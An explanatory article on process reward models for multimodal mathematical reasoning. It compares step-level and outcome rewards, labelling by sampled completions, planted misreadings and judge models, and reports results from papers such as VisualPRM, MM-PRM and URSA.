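# Process reward models for multimodal mathematical and visual reasoning

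## What a process reward model does when the problem includes an image

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores every step of a written solution. Researchers first built PRMs for text-only mathematics problems. Since 2025, several groups have built them for problems that come with an image, such as a geometry diagram, a chart or a visual puzzle. For these problems, a step's score has to reflect both whether the step follows from the earlier ones and whether its claims about the image are true. An alternative that takes fewer resources is to reward the solution as a whole, usually by checking its final answer. Much of the research on these PRMs tries to measure how much, if at all, scoring each step improves on whole-solution rewards.

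### Solutions, steps and scores

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text. It can answer a question about a diagram with just a number, but developers usually prompt or train it to write out its steps first, a format called chain of thought. The VLM that writes the solutions is called the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning. Because it picks each word partly at random, it can produce many different solutions to the same question.

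Step boundaries are a matter of convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on a new line, while the policy model in *MM-PRM* (2025) wraps each step in a pair of tags. In the training set behind *VisualPRM* (2025), by Wang, Gao and colleagues, the average solution has 5.6 steps of about 23 words each. A step of that length can easily include both a measurement read off the diagram and a deduction from it.

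The simplest score for a solution is the outcome reward. A program returns 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. This works only when the answer is already known, as in a training set. For new questions, a trained outcome reward model (ORM) takes in the whole solution and returns the probability p that the final answer is correct. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write this as p = ORM(q, x), where q is the question and x is the solution. A PRM returns a separate probability for each step, pₜ = PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ), based on the question, the previous steps and step t itself. If the problem includes an image, the image is part of q in both formulas.

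Developers usually train both ORMs and PRMs as yes/no classifiers. In *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the ORM's training loss has one term per solution and the PRM's has one term per step. The ORM's targets take almost no work to produce because they come from checking the final answer, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also gets a positive label. For the PRM's targets, a person or a procedure has to judge every step. *MM-PRM* shows a four-step solution to a geometry problem about parallel lines and an angle bisector. The trained PRM gave the first two steps scores of 0.83 and 0.68, and gave the third, which contains the mistake, 0.02.

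### A triangle and three solutions

Suppose a diagram shows a right triangle with legs marked 6 and 8, and the question asks for the area of the circle through its three corners. The two lengths appear only in the diagram. The hypotenuse is a diameter of the circle, so the remaining steps are to find its length with the Pythagorean theorem and apply the area formula. Candidate solution A is correct throughout. Candidate B misreads the 8 as a 9 but reasons validly from there. Candidate C reads the diagram correctly but uses the hypotenuse as the radius.

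| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: legs | 6 and 8 | 6 and 9 | 6 and 8 |
| Step 2: hypotenuse | 10 | √117 ≈ 10.82 | 10 |
| Step 3: radius | 5 | ≈ 5.41 | 10 |
| Step 4: area | 25π | 29.25π | 100π |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal PRM, all steps after a mistake wrong | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Ideal PRM, later steps judged on their own | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

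The outcome reward gives B and C the same score and A a different one. An ideal PRM also locates the errors, at the first step of B and the third step of C.

It is less clear how an ideal PRM should score the rest of B. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RelPRM*, check intermediate steps against the values the solution has already asserted, so B's hypotenuse and radius may count as correct because they are right for a 6-by-9 triangle. They check the last step against the true answer. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by training only on labels up to the first mistake. The choice can matter when the step scores are combined into one number. The average of B's four scores is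 0 under Uesato and colleagues' convention and one half under RelPRM's, while the lowest score is 0 under both.

Candidate B misreads a length in the diagram, a mistake that cannot occur in a text-only problem. If the question had stated the lengths in words, a scorer could have caught the 9 by comparing B's text with the question. Here, B would be a correct solution if the length were 9, so checking its wording and arithmetic will not reveal the mistake. The scorer has to read the 8 correctly from the diagram itself. Researchers call B's mistake a perception error, a false statement about what the image shows, and C's a reasoning error, a wrong deduction or calculation from what the solver read.

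A small test suggests that existing PRMs are much better at catching calculation errors than errors in reading the image. For each of 100 questions, Gui and colleagues wrote a correct and an incorrect version of one calculation step and one step about a visual relation. VisualPRM, the scorer that Wang, Gao and colleagues trained, gave the correct version the higher score in 95% of the calculation pairs but only 64% of the visual pairs, where chance would give 50%. In one triangle problem, VisualPRM gave the step 20cos(60°) = 10 a score of 0.818, which fell to 0.037 when the result was changed to 11. When another step was changed to describe a leg next to the marked angle as the opposite one, its score rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.963. A misread relation differs somewhat from a misread number, but to catch either, the scorer must check the step against the image.

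A solution can also contain a perception error and still receive the full outcome reward. Suppose a fourth solution states that the horizontal leg is 8 and the vertical leg is 6, when the diagram shows the reverse. The hypotenuse is still 10 and the area is still 25π, so the outcome reward is 1. Only a score on the first step could show that the solution misdescribed the diagram.

### What the scores are for

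The first use of a PRM is to choose among sampled solutions. In best-of-N, the policy model writes N solutions to a question, a scorer ranks them, and the system keeps the highest-ranked one. An ORM gives each solution a single score, but a PRM scores each step, so it needs a rule for combining the step scores, such as taking their mean or minimum. The usual alternative is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. It samples N solutions and keeps the most common final answer, so it needs no trained scorer.

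Suppose the 8 in the triangle diagram is badly printed, and four of eight sampled solutions end in 29.25π, three in 25π and one in 100π. Majority voting returns 29.25π, because independent samples from one VLM can repeat the same misreading. Best-of-8 with an ideal PRM returns the correct answer, 25π, and would do so even if only one of the eight samples were correct. If none were correct, no scorer could select a correct one.

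An ideal ORM would make the same choice, so a PRM's advantage in selection has to come from what real scorers learn. Lightman and colleagues point out that both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, that every step is fine, but for an incorrect solution the step labels also give the position of the first mistake. An ORM trained on B is given four steps and a zero, and has to infer what went wrong from many such examples. ORMs do learn this to some extent. Uesato and colleagues had their ORM make a prediction after every step and were surprised to find that the predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the outcome labels used in training. They warn that this may be specific to their dataset of grade-school word problems.

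The second use is to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, in which the policy model writes solutions and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. An outcome reward gives all of candidate C zero, including the two correct steps before its faulty third step. Step rewards can penalize the mistake itself. In text-only experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on Mistral-7B, a small open language model. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 28.6% before reinforcement learning, 31.3% after training with an ORM's reward at the end of each solution, and 33.0% after training with a PRM's reward at the end of each step. Multimodal work has mostly used a different algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution's reward with those of other solutions to the same question. Step-level direct preference optimization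 (DPO) uses step judgements without a reward model, training the policy model directly on pairs of a better and a worse next step.

### From text to images

The early results on text were mixed. Uesato and colleagues collected human step labels for 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems. When they used a PRM to choose among samples, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% for an ORM. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the harder MATH problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting at every N they tried, and the gap widened as N grew. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, the ORM's 63.8% and the majority's 61.3%. The two scorers were trained on quite different data, which may account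 for some of the gap between them, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where all the scorers trained on the same solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that grade-school problems take too few steps for the difference to show.

Human labels on this scale are expensive, so the next advance was to automate the labelling. *Math-Shepherd* (December 2023) labels a step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and checking whether it reaches the right answer. With 256 samples per problem from each of three language models, the resulting PRM beat majority voting on MATH by 1.6 to 5.1 points and an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1. In June 2024, Luo and colleagues at Google made the labelling more efficient with OmegaPRM, a search procedure that finds the first mistake in a solution. They used it to collect 1.5 million step labels.

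Several PRMs for problems with images appeared in the first half of 2025. URSA, the framework introduced in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), came out in January. It treats a mismatch between image and text as a separate error type and uses its PRM both for selection and in reinforcement learning. VisualPRM followed in March, with about 400,000 automatically labelled solutions and a separate test set of human step labels. In May, MM-PRM adapted OmegaPRM to images and produced over 700,000 step labels from only 10,000 school problems. The URSA and VisualPRM papers each describe their training data as the first of its kind. The general idea is slightly older, since a 2024 framework called AtomThink already combined a reward model with step-by-step search on multimodal mathematics, according to the survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025).

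### The benchmarks that recur

Most of the evidence on these models is accuracy on a handful of public problem sets. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest of the mathematical ones, with 6,141 questions about charts, function plots, geometry diagrams, puzzle figures and photographs, gathered from 31 datasets. MathVision is harder. *MathGLM-Vision* (2024) describes it as 3,040 problems with images from 19 mathematics competitions. *OlympiadBench* (2024) is harder still, with 8,476 olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, 57% of them with images.

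Three further sets are designed to show why a model fails. *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each of 2,612 diagram problems in six versions that shift information from the text into the picture, up to a vision-only version in which even the question is part of the image. Some VLMs of the time did better without the diagram, two of them by more than five points, which suggests that candidate B's kind of mistake was common. DynaMath and WeMath test robustness and understanding. *H-OPD* (2026), a training paper that uses both, describes DynaMath as 501 seed questions with ten variants each, made by changing the numbers or graphs in the image, and WeMath as problems broken into sub-problems.

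The remaining three go beyond mathematics. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) has 11,500 college-level questions with images, covering 30 subjects. *LogicVista* (2024) has 448 visual logic tasks of five types, and *PuzzleVQA* (2024) has puzzles about abstract visual patterns.

A model's score on a benchmark can depend heavily on the scoring rule. For DynaMath, Wang, Gao and colleagues report worst-case accuracy, which credits a seed question only if the model solves every variant, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 34.5%. The URSA paper reports average accuracy over the variants, and the same model scores 64.9%. On WeMath, GPT-4o scores 42.9% under the strict rule and 60.6% under the loose rule, according to *We-Math* (2024), the benchmark's own paper. Both gaps are larger than any gain over majority voting or an ORM in the text-only experiments above.

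## Labelling steps by sampling completions

Training a PRM requires solutions with a label on every step, and labelling by hand is slow. For the test set that accompanies VisualPRM, 13 annotators took three days to judge 26,950 steps. At that pace, the 2 million steps in VisualPRM's training set would take about 2,900 person-days. VisualPRM, MM-PRM and URSA instead get most of their labels by the automatic method of *Math-Shepherd*, which counts how often a model reaches the reference answer from a given step. This count does not measure whether the step itself is true.

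### The Monte Carlo score

A completion is a continuation of a partial solution to a final answer. The completing model receives the image, the question and the steps up to and including step i, and samples several completions. The Monte Carlo score of step i is the share of them that succeed:

mcᵢ = (completions from step i that reach the correct answer) / (completions sampled from step i)

In the triangle example, candidate B's first step misreads the leg of 8 as a 9. The completing model receives the figure, the question and this step, which gives the legs as 6 and 9, and writes 16 completions. If 14 of them keep the 9 and get the wrong area, while two re-read the figure, use the 8 and reach 25π, the step scores 2/16 = 0.125.

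Developers can train on this score directly as a soft label, here 0.125, or convert it to a hard label, which is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is usually 0, so one successful completion is enough for a label of 1, and B's first step enters the training set as correct despite its false statement about the image. Luo and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a partial solution should be right if it can lead to the right answer. They make an exception for false positives, which include B's first step.

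### Scoring every step

VisualPRM uses the formula to label every step of every solution in its training set, VisualPRM400K. The questions and images come from a collection called MMPR, and VLMs from the open InternVL2.5 family write four solutions to each question. If a solution has more than 12 steps, the pipeline merges neighbouring steps until 12 remain, which limits the number of completions needed. It then samples 16 completions from each step. The 400,000 solutions contain about 2 million steps, so this takes roughly 32 million completions, or about 80 per solution.

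About 10% of the steps were labelled incorrect because all 16 completions failed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later release, version 1.1, has 565,000 solutions and 3.17 million steps, of which only 3.57% are labelled incorrect. Fewer than 8% of those solutions contain both correct and incorrect steps. Human annotators marked 29% of the steps in VisualPRM's test set incorrect. The rates are not directly comparable, because the test set has different questions and solutions from different models, but the labelling rule also lowers the share of incorrect steps, since a step counts as correct if just one of its 16 completions succeeds.

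### Searching for the first error

Scoring every step is wasteful if the aim is only to find a solution's first error. Luo and colleagues used a binary search instead, and *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* does the same for URSA, calling it binary error locating. The search starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and samples 16 completions from its middle step. If at least one reaches the correct answer, the steps up to the middle are presumed sound and the search moves to the later half. If none does, the first error is presumably at or before the middle step, and the search moves to the earlier half. This repeats until one step remains.

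For a 12-step solution with its first error at step 7, the search probes step 6 and finds a successful completion, then probes steps 9, 8 and 7 and finds none, which leaves step 7 as the only candidate. The search needs at most four probes for any 12-step solution, whereas scoring every step takes 12, so it saves at least eight probes, or 128 of 192 completions. The saving grows with length because the number of probes rises with the logarithm of the number of steps.

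URSA ran the search on about 553,000 wrong solutions, which took about 20 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. It added about 180,000 solutions with correct final answers and marked every step in them as correct without sampling completions. A solution that swaps the triangle's two legs but still arrives at 25π would therefore have its misreading marked as correct.

Binary search also assumes that some completions succeed from every step before the first error, and that once all completions from one step fail, all completions from later steps fail too. Scoring every step does not require this assumption, which can be false on a hard problem. If all 16 completions from a correct step happen to fail, the search moves to earlier steps and never reaches the real error later in the solution.

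Lucky recoveries are a problem for both methods. Suppose that all completions from candidate B's second step fail, because by then the text contains both the 9 and a hypotenuse of √117. The search probes step 2 and finds no success, then probes step 1 and finds the two lucky completions, so it places the first error at step 2. The misreading gets a positive label, and a valid use of the Pythagorean theorem is labelled as the first error. Scoring every step would give these two steps the same labels. A PRM trained on many such cases would learn to flag perception errors one step too late. URSA's training set also includes labels from misreadings that a model deliberately inserted, and these labels do not depend on completions.

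The search locates only the first error, so developers need a convention for labelling the steps after it. URSA marks them all as incorrect, which causes problems when the PRM supplies rewards for reinforcement learning.

### Growing a tree of solutions

OmegaPRM, the text-only method of Luo and colleagues, keeps its completions in a tree, whereas plain binary search discards them after counting the successes. The root is the question, each node is a partial solution, and each branch adds one or more steps. Each node stores its Monte Carlo score and the completions sampled from it. Every completion yields a full solution, so another binary search can start from any that ends in a wrong answer.

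The procedure repeats three operations:

1. Select a stored completion.
2. Run a binary search on it, sampling eight completions at each probe, and add the partial solutions before the first error to the tree as new nodes.
3. Update the scores and the count of visits to each node.

Only completions from nodes with a score strictly between 0 and 1 are candidates for selection. Among these, the procedure takes the completion r from node s with the highest value of Q(s, r) + U(s). The first term is

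Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) × β^(length of r / L)

with α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 tokens (short pieces of text). Take a 500-token completion with a wrong answer. If it starts from a node with a score of 0.875, Q is about 0.83. If it starts from a node with a score of 0.125, Q is about 0.49. The search therefore looks first at failures from positions where the model usually succeeds, on the theory that a PRM gains most from learning to spot avoidable mistakes. The second term, U(s), is larger for nodes with few visits, so the search doesn't stay in one part of the tree.

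With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues produced 200,000 labelled examples by scoring every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM. They then used a random tenth of the OmegaPRM examples.

*MM-PRM* adapts the search to images by keeping the picture in the context at every node. It uses MM-K12, a set of 10,000 school problems, half multiple-choice and half fill-in-the-blank. For each problem, the search stops after 200 rounds or 1,000 completions. It produced about 747,000 step labels in total.

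These limits suggest a saving smaller than 75-fold. If every problem used its full allowance, the search sampled 10 million completions, or about 13 per label, compared with 16 per label in VisualPRM400K. The actual number of completions may be much lower. The labels also cover far fewer questions. MM-K12 has about 75 labels per question, while VisualPRM400K has about 20 for each of roughly 100,000 questions. Many labels in one tree share the same opening steps, so the 75 labels are not independent.

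The number of labels may not matter much. Li and colleagues trained a PRM on a random quarter of VisualPRM400K version 1.1, and its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on VisualPRM's human-labelled test set was 63.4, compared with 65.1 for a PRM trained on the full set.

### What the score measures

A Monte Carlo score estimates the chance that a particular model, continuing from a given step, will reach the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts this chance is called a value model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, regardless of which model continues from it. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in Monte Carlo labels to the limits of the completing model.

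An example from VisualPRM400K shows how far a step's score can diverge from its correctness. The question asks for the date in a scanned letter, and the solution has five steps. Of the 16 completions sampled from each step, the numbers that reach the correct answer are 1, 3, 2, 9 and 0, in order. The first step only announces that some steps will follow, so it contains nothing that could be false. Its low score reflects how rarely the model gets this question right, and with one fewer success the step would have been labelled incorrect.

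The label also depends on which model completes the solution. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a text-only example about two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution contains the false step 133 = 13 × 10. A weak model continues from this step and gets the wrong answer. A strong model finds that the resulting numbers are not whole, tries other factors and reaches the correct answer, 205. The false step is therefore labelled incorrect when the weak model completes the solution, but correct when the strong model does.

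Wang, Liu and colleagues compared such labels with the human labels in PRM800K on 50 questions, using eight completions per step. The hard labels were accurate for 78.2% of steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 83.4% with a 72-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose to 94.1% on steps where the two models gave the same label, and the group keeps only those steps for training. Because most steps in PRM800K are correct, these overall figures don't show how many incorrect steps were labelled positive.

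A stronger completing model fails less often from correct steps, but it also recovers more often from wrong ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes using a language model to check whether each successful completion explicitly revises or rejects the step under test. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. Both of candidate B's successes would then count as failures, and its score would fall from 0.125 to 0. This check can't detect completions that use the 8 without comment or pick the right option by luck.

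Trained PRMs also seem to reflect the difference between whether a step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained one text-only PRM on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels and another on 264,000 samples from PRM800K with human labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the human-labelled PRM had an average F1 of 56.5 and the Monte Carlo one 40.1. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions, the Monte Carlo one did slightly better, choosing correctly 65.9% of the time against 64.9%. The two PRMs were trained on different solutions as well as different labels, so the labels may not explain all of these differences. Still, the results are what one would expect if Monte Carlo labels teach a PRM to predict success rather than to find mistakes.

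### How often a false step passes

The size of the problem under the "above 0" rule is easy to calculate. Let r be the probability that one completion from a step reaches the correct answer. If K completions are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)^K

If the model recovers from a misreading only 5% of the time, the probability of a positive label with 16 completions is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, so about 56% of such misreadings would enter the training data as correct steps.

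Guessing has a stronger effect. On a four-option question, a completion that reasons wrongly can still pick the right letter about one time in four. The probability that at least one of 16 such completions succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, about 99%, so the hard label carries almost no information about the step. This matters for MM-K12, where half of the questions are multiple-choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions in their data as open ones to discourage guessing.

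Sampling more completions makes this rule more lenient, even though larger samples normally improve an estimate. At a 5% recovery rate, the chance of a positive label is 34% with eight completions, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The table gives the probability that a step gets a positive label from 16 completions at three thresholds.

| Chance that one completion succeeds | Score above 0 | Score above 0.125 | Score above 0.25 |
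|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 99% | 80% | 37% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 96% |

Requiring a score above 0.125 rejects nearly all misreadings with a 5% recovery rate, though most guessable ones still pass. But the first row also applies to a true step in a question so hard that the model solves it one time in 20, so that step's chance of being labelled correct also falls from 56% to 4%. Neither a threshold nor a soft label can separate the two steps, because their scores have the same distribution.

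Soft labels avoid a binary cutoff but have sampling error. Li and colleagues give the variance of the score as r(1 − r)/K. For a step with a true value of r = 0.5 and K = 16 completions, the standard deviation is √(0.25/16) = 0.125, so two equally promising steps could easily receive 0.375 and 0.625. Halving the error would take 64 completions per step. These errors are as likely to be high as low, so a PRM can average over them across many examples, but it cannot average out correct guesses, which raise the score of every false step in a multiple-choice question.

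### Hard labels or soft labels

The strongest result for soft labels in multimodal work comes from *MM-PRM*, which argues that the score carries information about the problem's difficulty and the step's importance that a yes/no label discards. The paper compares a PRM trained on soft labels with one trained on hard labels with a threshold of 0. Each PRM chose among 16 solutions to each of the 500 MM-K12 test problems, ranking them by mean step score. The soft-label PRM chose a correct solution for 43.0% of the problems and the hard-label PRM for 34.4%. The policy model's accuracy without a PRM was 33.9%, so the hard-label PRM improved on it by only 0.5 percentage points.

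The size of that gap depends on the aggregation rule. Soft labels score higher under all six rules compared, but the 8.6-point gap is one of the larger ones. When solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, soft labels lead by 37.4% to 36.8%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

For VisualPRM, Wang, Gao and colleagues kept hard labels and raised the threshold, hoping to remove false positives. In the appendix to their paper, a threshold of 0 gives 41.1% accuracy when VisualPRM chooses among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and an F1 of 62.0 on human step labels. The figures are 40.5% and 60.7 at a threshold of 0.125, and 40.0% and 60.2 at 0.25. A fourth setting, printed as 0.625 but probably 0.0625, gives 40.4% and 61.0. Every threshold above 0 did slightly worse on both measures.

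These two results are compatible. *MM-PRM* compares soft labels with hard labels at a threshold of 0, while the VisualPRM experiment compares only hard labels, at several thresholds. Both results suggest that the difference between a low score and a score of 0 is worth keeping, because soft labels preserve it and higher thresholds erase it.

This conflicts with the findings of Li and colleagues, who tested both choices on VisualPRM400K version 1.1. They trained PRMs from two open VLMs and measured F1 on VisualPRM's human-labelled test set.

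| Training label | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, score above 0 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Hard, score above 1/16 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard, score above 2/16 | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft | 61.5 | 62.2 |

The first three rows agree with the VisualPRM result. Li and colleagues suggest that low-scoring steps include both incorrect steps whose completions reached the right answer by chance and correct steps in hard problems, and that a stricter threshold labels too many of the correct steps as negative. The result in the last row goes in the opposite direction from *MM-PRM*'s. Li and colleagues' explanation is that soft labels push the PRM to fit sampling noise.

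The results may differ because the tests differ. *MM-PRM* measures how well the scorer picks solutions with correct answers, and an estimate of future success is well suited to that. Li and colleagues measure agreement with people about individual steps. The text-only evidence doesn't support this explanation, though. Luo and colleagues classified individual steps and found soft labels more accurate, at 70.1% against 63.3%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found soft and hard labels about equal at locating errors, and hard labels slightly better at choosing among eight solutions, at 65.5% against 64.4%. After they removed solutions on which a judge model disagreed about the location of the error, hard labels were clearly better.

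Differences in the training data are a more promising explanation. OmegaPRM's search repeatedly returns to partial solutions with scores between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0 gives them all the same label, whether they score 0.125 or 0.875. The multiple-choice half of MM-K12 makes this worse, since guessing raises the scores of most false steps above 0. In VisualPRM400K version 1.1 the average score is 0.86, so the hard and soft labels are already close for most steps, and rounding up loses less information. Nobody has tested this explanation by training both kinds of PRM on both datasets. A developer with a new dataset can compare the two kinds of label with only one extra training run, because both come from the same completions.

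## Labels from judge models and planted errors

A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely a step is to lead to the correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. Developers can label correctness more directly by planting an error at a known place in a correct solution or by having a stronger model judge each step. They can also keep the Monte Carlo labels but train only on those most likely to be right, which takes fewer resources.

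### Planting a misreading

About 302,000 of the 1.1 million solutions in URSA's PRM training set contain a planted misreading. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* calls the method misinterpretation insertion. It takes a solution with a correct final answer and prompts Gemini 1.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google VLM, to do three things:

1. List what the image shows and find where the solution relies on it.
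2. Change one of these conditions to a similar one, such as a nearby point on a graph.
3. Continue from the changed step to a wrong answer, labelling the earlier steps correct and the changed step and all later ones incorrect.

In the triangle example, this procedure could turn candidate A into candidate B by changing the leg length from 8 to 9. B's first step then counts as incorrect, regardless of how many completions from it would still reach the correct answer.

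The prompt bans words such as "misread" from the altered solution, because a PRM could learn to look for those words instead of checking the image.

The method has two weaknesses. As in URSA's fully correct solutions, a misreading that didn't affect the original answer would keep its positive label if it came before the planted error. Planted errors may also differ from those policy models make on their own.

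The URSA paper measures what the planted data contribute by training one PRM without them and another without the labels from binary search. Each PRM then chooses among 32 solutions from URSA-8B, the framework's policy model. MathVista-GPS is the geometry part of MathVista.

| Selection method | MathVista-GPS | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, all data | 87.2 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
| PRM, no planted errors | 83.2 | 53.9 | 34.5 |
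| PRM, no search-based labels | 83.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 |
| Majority voting | 85.4 | 50.7 | 33.1 |

On MathVista-GPS, the PRM beats majority voting only when it is trained on both kinds of data. But the four-point gain from planted errors there is unusually large. The gain is 1.1 and 0.6 points on the other two benchmarks, and 1.5 to 1.8 points on all three with a second policy model, AtomThink-EMOVA.

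The third row is a poor measure of the effect of search-based labels because dropping them also drops all 180,000 fully correct solutions, leaving a training set in which every solution contains an error.

### Valid deductions from a false premise

URSA's rule for later steps labels some valid algebra as incorrect. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the coefficients of a cubic function from its graph. Gemini changes the point (−3, −8) to (−3, −7), substitutes the points into the equation and solves for the coefficients. All the algebra is valid, and the result, a = 5/6, b = 3/2, c = −1/3 and d = 1, is the cubic through the altered points. URSA still labels every step from the misreading on as incorrect.

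Other papers differ on how to label steps that rely on an earlier error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step labels for advanced mathematics, uses the same rule as URSA, so annotators mark a step incorrect if it relies in any way on an earlier incorrect step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the question by deleting everything after the first error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) gives such steps a separate label, "accumulation error".

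*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, distinguishes more finely between steps that follow a perception error. If a solution wrongly reports a dog bark, a later step that only restates the current reasoning can still count as correct. A step that uses the bark to choose an answer is incorrect, but it counts as a perception error rather than a reasoning error. Under this rule, candidate B's use of the Pythagorean theorem would also be a perception error.

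URSA's labels can be read as describing the solution so far instead of the single step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines its labels this way, arguing that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined after the first error. Each label then indicates whether the solution contains an error by that point, so all steps from the first error onward get the same label. This suits best-of-N selection, where the valid steps in candidate B should not raise its average score.

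The rule suits other uses less well. When step scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy model is penalized for valid deductions. Also, if a solution misreads the 8 as a 9, then corrects the mistake and finishes correctly, its later steps would still count as incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), which studies text-only models that check their own work, labels a step incorrect if it builds on an error and correct if it fixes one. URSA's solutions with planted errors all continue to a wrong answer, so they give a PRM no examples of a successful correction.

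A PRM could also report different kinds of error separately. The text-only model in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) predicts two types of error for each step before it predicts an overall score. One type is inconsistency with the question or earlier steps. A multimodal version could report that B's arithmetic is correct but its premise contradicts the figure.

### Asking a stronger model

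Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, used a judge model to label the VL-PRM300K dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions to each question and had to describe the image in perception steps before starting its reasoning steps. OpenAI's o4-mini then reviewed the steps in order and stopped at the first error.

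The group also sampled 16 completions from each step, but used them only to check solutions in which o4-mini found no error. It discarded 13,153 of these solutions because the Monte Carlo labels disagreed with o4-mini. When o4-mini did find an error, the group accepted its verdict regardless of the completions.

The final dataset has 290,000 solutions and 1.32 million steps, of which 17% are incorrect. Perception errors make up 86% of the incorrect steps and reasoning errors 14%. Ong and colleagues say in one passage that they discarded the steps after an error, and in another that they marked those steps negative. The counts fit the first description, since the number of incorrect steps equals the number of solutions with an error.

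These percentages mostly reflect one source, RAVEN, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver picks the missing tile of a 3 × 3 grid from eight options. RAVEN supplies 197,028 of the 224,315 incorrect steps. In the other five sources, which include charts, science diagrams and simple arithmetic with pictures, only about 4% of steps are incorrect.

The judge marked only about 3% of the RAVEN solutions fully correct. Either GPT-4.1 describes these puzzles very badly or o4-mini is too strict, and the counts alone don't show which. This matters because these verdicts supply 88% of the dataset's error labels.

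The judge's labels and the Monte Carlo labels agree on only about 20% of incorrect samples. Guessing could explain much of the disagreement. If completions from a false step in a RAVEN puzzle pick one of the eight options at random, the chance that at least one of 16 is right is 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 88%. With a threshold of 0, one right completion is enough for Monte Carlo labelling to pass a step, so it would pass most false steps and agreement would be low even if the judge were perfect. But agreement would also be low if the judge, o4-mini, often flagged correct steps.

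A better test is to train a PRM on each kind of label and see which chooses better solutions. Ong and colleagues found that judge labels gave substantially better results than Monte Carlo labels with a threshold of 0. Judge labels also did better overall than Monte Carlo labels with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Random guesses among eight options would rarely reach those thresholds, so guessing doesn't fully explain the difference. Some of the advantage may come from the ability of the judge, o4-mini, since its labels reflect what a strong reasoning model can work out about each step.

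### What perception labels add

Because the perception steps are separate, Ong and colleagues could test how much perception errors contribute to training. They trained a second set of PRMs without the solutions that contain these errors. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter PRM, averaged over MMMU, MathVista, PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA (a set of algorithmic puzzles).

| Policy model | No PRM | PRM without perception errors | PRM with all data |
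|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.0 | 62.9 | 63.4 |

Perception errors add 2.5 to 3.1 points for the two smaller policy models and less than one point for the two larger ones. The group attributes the difference to larger models perceiving images better, which leaves fewer misreadings for the PRM to catch.

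Part of the gain could come from having more incorrect steps to learn from, since removing perception errors cuts their number from 224,000 to roughly 31,000. A second experiment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. When the group cut the dataset to 131,000 solutions with 66,000 incorrect steps, mainly by dropping RAVEN puzzles, the 7B PRM's averages changed by about half a point or less.

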